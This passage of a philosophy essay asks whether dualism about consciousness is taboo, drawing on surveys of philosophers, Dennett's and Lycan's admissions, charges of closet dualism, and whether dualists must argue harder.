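Support for non-physicalism fell slightly in comparable departments, so its apparent five-point gain comes from asking different people, not from philosophers changing their minds. The most popular answer about zombies is the one that a posteriori physicalists give. In 2020 more people rejected physicalism than thought zombies possible, so some non-physicalists must have reasons for their view other than the possibility of zombies.

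Not all non-physicalists are dualists. A separate question in 2020 asked specifically about consciousness. Of those who answered, 33.0% chose functionalism, 22.0% dualism, 13.3% the identity theory, 7.5% panpsychism and 4.5% eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists. According to *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), about three-quarters of the non-physicalists were dualists and a quarter were panpsychists.

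The 22% figure is probably too high, because most respondents to this question had volunteered to answer extra questions. Among those who were required to see it, including people who skipped it, 17.9% chose dualism. When Bourget and Chalmers weighted these answers to match the profession by gender and specialism, the figure fell to 15.1%. Even so, dualism has more support than some people expect. Tallis, in *Cut-Price Dualism*, was surprised by the 22%, because he thinks dualists still can't explain how mind and matter affect each other.

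In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess the results of their survey. They suggest that a view becomes received wisdom when most people believe that most people believe it. If philosophers wrongly thought that nearly all their colleagues were physicalists, they would demand more argument from a dualist than the real balance of opinion justified. Leaving out those who chose neither side, 67.6% of respondents were physicalists, and the average guess was 72.4%. So philosophers overestimated support for physicalism by less than five points. Their guesses were much less accurate on other questions, and they underestimated support for scientific realism by almost 20 points. Mistakes about what colleagues think therefore can't explain much of dualism's low standing.

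It is harder to count dualists among scientists. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022) put 22 questions to people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness and analyzed 166 responses. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* asked 249 people recruited through social media, 106 of them experts, which theories of consciousness seemed most promising. But a preference for global workspace theory or integrated information theory is weak evidence of whether someone is a dualist, because a dualist can accept either.

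*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* uses a more direct method, a global survey in which neuroscientists rated their agreement with five statements about mind and brain, including one dualist and one physicalist. Because a person can partly agree with more than one statement, the ratings don't give a count of how many neuroscientists hold each view that could be compared with the philosophers' answers.

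The philosopher John Searle wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 1997 that he thought most people in philosophy, psychology, neurobiology and cognitive science accepted some form of materialism, and that the only substance dualists he knew of had a religious commitment to the soul. However, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) found that physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes are both common among the public.

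Dualism is therefore a minority view among philosophers, but not a rare one. If about one in six accept it and nearly a third reject physicalism, anyone who calls dualism taboo must mean something other than that few philosophers support it.

### A rule, a confession and an admission

Searle thought that functionalism was appealing in large part because "Dualism seems unscientific and therefore unacceptable." According to Lycan, Tyler Burge and others have gone further and compared the naturalistic picture of the world to a political or religious ideology. Lycan calls this an overstatement, but several leading physicalists have written things that seem to support the comparison.

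In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett adopted "the apparently dogmatic rule that dualism is to be avoided at all costs". He conceded that he had no conclusive proof that every form of dualism was false, but he thought that accepting dualism was giving up. He also argued that dualism's account of how minds move bodies conflicts with physics, that the idea of such an influence is incoherent, and that dualism puts the mind beyond the reach of science. Quoted without these arguments, the rule looks like dismissal without argument.

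The dualist John Foster replied that Dennett's reasoning fails on all three grounds. He added that this is a serious problem for Dennett's own theory, because its defence depends on ruling dualism out. Many readers find it hard to believe that an account of what the brain does could be a complete account of pain. They have more reason to accept one if every alternative is hopeless than if dualism is still available.

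Dennett's appeal to physics belongs with the causal argument, and it is a problem only for dualists who think that experiences change what happens in the brain. He argued that this idea is incoherent using the example of Casper, a cartoon ghost who glides through walls but can also catch a falling towel. Dennett thought that anything able to move a physical thing must itself be physical, though perhaps of some unfamiliar kind. This principle implies that Casper would count as physical, but it doesn't rule out his existence. If experiences moved neurons in a way that no present-day physicist would recognise, a dualist would regard that as a victory even if people called it physical.

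The remaining reason for treating dualism as taboo, that it ends scientific inquiry, depends on the kind of dualism. If souls acted on brains without following any laws, scientists might have nothing to study. But Chalmers, a dualist, wants scientists to look for principles connecting experience with the brain. A physicalist might do the same experiments, so it is hard to see what scientific inquiry Chalmers has given up.

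Smart was more open than Dennett about his starting point. He wrote that he found it "frankly unbelievable" that physics should explain everything except sensations, and he called these remarks "largely a confession of faith". Lycan shares Smart's disbelief and quotes him with approval, but points out that a refusal to believe is not an argument. Smart then gave an argument from simplicity, so the most he did wrong was believe the conclusion before he argued for it, and that is not unusual in philosophy.

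Lycan had been a materialist for forty years when he wrote *Giving Dualism its Due*. He once thought the arguments favoured materialism, but came to think that the arguments on both sides fail, and admits, "I do not proportion my belief to the evidence." He now describes the four objections to dualism he listed in a 1987 book as the usual perfunctory throat-clearing. He can't recall Gilbert Ryle ever arguing for materialism, only against Descartes, and says U. T. Place didn't argue for it either.

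Lycan thinks consciousness is a lesser difficulty for materialism than explaining how a physical state can be *about* something, as a belief can be about Trafalgar Square. He regards materialists' attempts to explain this as a dismal failure. Yet he says he has no sympathy with any dualist view and never will.

This is strong evidence that some physicalists dismiss dualism without adequate argument, because Lycan had no obvious motive to say so if it weren't true. But physicalists may still have an adequate argument. If simplicity deserves more weight than Lycan gives it, as the case of salt suggests, his belief may be better supported than he thinks.

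Lycan's admission also mainly concerns the soul. Physicalists have not treated the arguments for property dualism this way. Loar, Hill, McLaughlin, Papineau and Balog developed detailed theories of phenomenal concepts, largely to answer Kripke, Jackson and Chalmers. Their answers may not succeed, but philosophers who refused to take dualism seriously would not have needed to give any.

### Closet dualists

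Some people use "dualist" as an accusation against self-described physicalists. Papineau (1998), in *Outing the closet dualist*, suspects that much of the desire for a theory of consciousness comes from "closet dualism". He complains that theorists begin by asking how consciousness "arises" from brain activity, as though it were something extra, and then merely list the brain processes they think involve consciousness. Chalmers has noticed the same habit and would like these theorists to be consistent dualists. Papineau thinks that if they stopped believing in something extra, they would stop looking for a general theory.

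Papineau compares consciousness with locomotion. Different animals move in different ways, and nobody expects them all to share a physical feature beyond what the word "locomotion" means. He thinks bats, birds and octopuses may similarly have different ways of being conscious. We can decide how much complexity to require before we call something conscious, but he doesn't regard this as a substantial scientific question.

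The accusation seems unfair to many of the people it is aimed at. Chemists who wanted to know what salt was did not assume it was something more than its chemical composition. A physicalist can likewise wonder which physical state pain is, and whether an octopus is ever in that state. Papineau would answer that part of this question is about where to draw a line. That may be right for borderline cases, but people who know what pain is like will find it hard to believe that whether an octopus feels it depends on how we decide to use a word. They can resist Papineau's conclusion without believing pain is non-physical.

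If someone infers that a person believes in a special property because that person has a special way of thinking about pain, they rely on the step from concepts to reality that a posteriori physicalists reject. Papineau does not make this mistake in general, since he accepts conceptual duality himself. But he has faced a similar complaint from Tartaglia, who regards the kind of phenomenal concepts Papineau defends as a legacy of dualism.

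Misunderstandings of this kind are common outside academic philosophy too. *Why it’s so hard to talk about Consciousness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, divides people into two camps. People in one camp think that a complete explanation of why we say we are conscious would leave nothing to explain. People in the other think that experience itself also needs explaining, though many agree that nothing happens outside the laws of physics. In an invented conversation in the post, one person insists that experience obviously exists and the other keeps asking what that means. The post warns that such exchanges can end with one side calling the other unscientific and being called wilfully obtuse in return.

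In 2015 the neuroscientists Liad Mudrik and Uri Maoz accused their own field of closet dualism. They argued that few neuroscientists openly accept Descartes's view, but many write as if a person and that person's brain were two subjects, each with its own thoughts and wishes, as in "Your brain decided before you did." Mudrik and Maoz are right that such sentences are confusing, but the wording is weak evidence of what anyone believes, just as talking about the sunrise is weak evidence of believing that the sun orbits the earth. Such sentences also don't express property dualism, which doesn't treat the brain as a second person with its own opinions.

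Searle is harder to classify. He thinks that the brain causes consciousness and that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain. But he also thinks it has a "first-person ontology", meaning that an experience exists only as someone's experience, and that no third-person description can capture it. Many readers took this to be property dualism, a label he rejected in his 2002 article "Why I Am Not a Property Dualist". Their reading is understandable, because his claim concerns what exists and not only how people think. Whether it amounts to dualism depends on whether the physical facts could all have been the same without the experience. Searle denies that they could, given the actual laws of nature, but a property dualist can say the same.

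Dennett's (1993) *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* criticises Searle without calling him a dualist. Searle had imagined doctors replacing a patient's failing brain, bit by bit, with silicon chips. In one version, the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while the body behaves normally, so the patient goes blind but hears their own voice say that it sees something red. Searle took this to show that behaviour could continue after consciousness had gone.

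Dennett objected that the patient's consciousness might be fading while a new one, supported by the chips, took over the body and spoke. The patient couldn't detect this from the inside, and on Searle's view nobody else could detect it from the outside. Dennett thought this undermined Searle's claim that irreducible consciousness poses no problem for science. He was often scornful in the review, but granted that common sense was on Searle's side at the outset and concluded that it was too early for the orthodox to declare victory.

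### Does dualism harm careers?

There is little direct evidence on whether dualism is treated as taboo. One good test would be to send referees two versions of a paper that differed only in whether they concluded in favor of dualism or physicalism, but nobody seems to have tried it. The nearest evidence concerns the study of consciousness in general. Papineau recalls that for most of the twentieth century consciousness was "a dirty word in academic circles". Psychologists associated it with the failure of introspectionism, and philosophers as different as Wittgenstein and Quine denied that it had any important role in philosophy. By 1998, he says, even the most scientific psychologists were "allowed" to talk about it. Respondents to the internet survey of consciousness science mostly thought that jobs and funding were harder to get in that field than in other areas of neuroscience.

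These remarks suggest that working on consciousness was once risky and perhaps still is. But the risk affected physicalists and dualists alike. B. Alan Wallace's book *The Taboo of Subjectivity* (2000) is about a taboo on studying subjective experience, not a taboo on dualism.

Surveys of philosophers provide a rough check on whether dualism seriously harms people's careers. If it did, one might expect to find fewer non-physicalists in the most prestigious departments. In 2020, non-physicalists made up 25.8% of philosophers in the departments comparable to those of 2009, against about 31% overall when people who skipped the question are also counted. But these departments also had fewer theists, who were much more likely to reject physicalism, so the difference may have more to do with religion than with any penalty for dualism. The surveys can't settle the matter, since no one recorded the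 views of people who failed to get jobs.

Chalmers himself is the most obvious counterexample. He defended dualism in *The Conscious Mind* near the start of his career, and the book made him one of the best-known philosophers of mind. Searle, who disliked the book, reported that philosophers and cognitive scientists were debating it at conferences and that many hailed it as a breakthrough. He suspected they liked it because it combined the functionalism they wanted "on ideological grounds" with an admission that consciousness was irreducible. If so, Chalmers succeeded partly because his dualism did not challenge the rest of cognitive science.

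Other distinguished philosophers are also dualists. Balog reproduces a list that Chalmers posted on his weblog in 2005 of 29 recent or long-standing converts to dualism, including Kripke, Burge, Gertler, Alvin Plantinga and Richard Swinburne. Balog adds that most philosophers working on the mind–body problem were "still (?) physicalists", and the question mark suggests that this majority no longer seemed entirely secure.

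The list shows that people can defend dualism and remain respectable, but it is poor evidence about what happens to people without a reputation. Kripke was already famous when he argued that pain is not the firing of C-fibres. A graduate student who wanted to defend souls might get a different reception, especially as Lycan felt the need to assure his admirers that they "need not worry about my allegiance". He was joking, but the joke works only if everyone knows which side he was supposed to be on. He also compared playing a committed dualist in a seminar to being a cat burglar for a few months.

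The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that property dualists suffer serious professional harm. They may still face a milder disadvantage, such as having to answer objections that physicalists can ignore, and people who believe in souls may face a larger one.

### Should dualists have to argue harder?

Physicalists might reply that dualists *should* have to argue harder. A presumption against a view is weaker than a taboo, because enough evidence can overturn it. Most physicalists, as Mørch notes, think that modern science supports their position. The best case for a presumption against dualism comes from the record of scientific explanation, which the LessWrong post sums up by saying that people have claimed fire, intelligence and life to be metaphysically special, with a success rate of zero. One can set out the argument as follows:

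1. People have often thought that some phenomenon needed an ingredient beyond ordinary physical processes.
2. Scientists have usually gone on to explain the phenomenon without it.
3. Consciousness is similar enough to those phenomena for the record to be a guide.
4. So, before we consider any particular argument for dualism, we should expect consciousness not to need an extra ingredient either.

Papineau describes two precedents from nineteenth-century physics that make the record more mixed than a success rate of zero. Physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules and concluded that it was nothing extra. They failed to explain electromagnetism by mechanical processes, and Maxwell and others added it to the basic features of nature. Physicalists think consciousness will turn out to be like heat, while Chalmers thinks it is like electromagnetism.

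This reply shows that scientists sometimes have to add to their list of basic features, but it doesn't help every dualist. Physicists accepted electromagnetic fields because they could measure how the fields move things. Nobody could find a similar reason to add experiences to the list if experiences have no physical effects, and if they do have effects, physiologists ought to find those effects in the brain.

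Dualists have a better reply to the third step. Every success in the record explains structure and dynamics, and dualists never denied that science could do that. Physicists explained what heat does, for example, but not why it feels as it does to a person by a fire. So the record would be the same if dualists were right about how pain feels.

A physicalist can answer that people who believed in a life force also thought life was a special case. That is a reason to distrust a feeling that consciousness is special. But the dualist has named a specific difference, and the physicalist needs to show that it doesn't matter, perhaps with an account of phenomenal concepts. The record alone can't show this, because it creates a strong presumption that the causes of behaviour are physical but a much weaker one that feelings are.

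The LessWrong post gives a different reply on behalf of those who think experience needs explaining. It argues that any evidence against the reality of experience would undermine itself, because the evidence has to reach someone through experience, as when a scientist reads a result from a screen. This argument has some force against illusionists, though they would say that reading a screen only requires the scientist to take in the information. It doesn't challenge other physicalists, who agree that the scientist has an experience and think the experience is physical.

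Papineau adds that dualism may not even solve the problem that makes it attractive. If we are puzzled about why a physical state should feel a certain way, he asks how it helps to learn that the brain contains a further ingredient, since we could still ask why that ingredient feels as it does. A dualist can answer that the ingredient simply is the feeling, so there is no further question. But a physicalist who identifies the feeling with a brain state wants to give the same answer, and dualists do not accept it. They would have to explain why only a physical identity needs a reason that we can see, and they usually do so by appealing to the difference between structure and feeling.

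Lycan admits that he always felt free to dismiss dualism until someone gave him a valid deductive argument with premises he had to accept. He also admits that philosophers hold their opponents to higher standards than they hold themselves. Lycan's demand for such an argument would also let a dualist dismiss physicalism, since dualists can reject premises of the causal argument for it. A reasonable presumption in favor of physicalism would make it the better choice when the arguments are otherwise equal, but philosophers would still have to find out whether they are.

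Dennett's worry about giving up on science suggests a more limited rule. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) wanted a method for assessing whether AI systems could be conscious. They include dualism and property dualism in their survey of positions and set aside the question of what consciousness ultimately is. For methodological rather than metaphysical reasons, they exclude only views on which nobody could discover how experience relates to a system's organisation.

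This rule is better than avoiding dualism at all costs because it excludes what Dennett had reason to fear without excluding everything called dualism. It rules out souls that obey no discoverable laws, but allows a property dualist who expects such laws and wants to find them. It would also rule out a physicalist who believed that every pain is a brain state but that no one could ever find out which.
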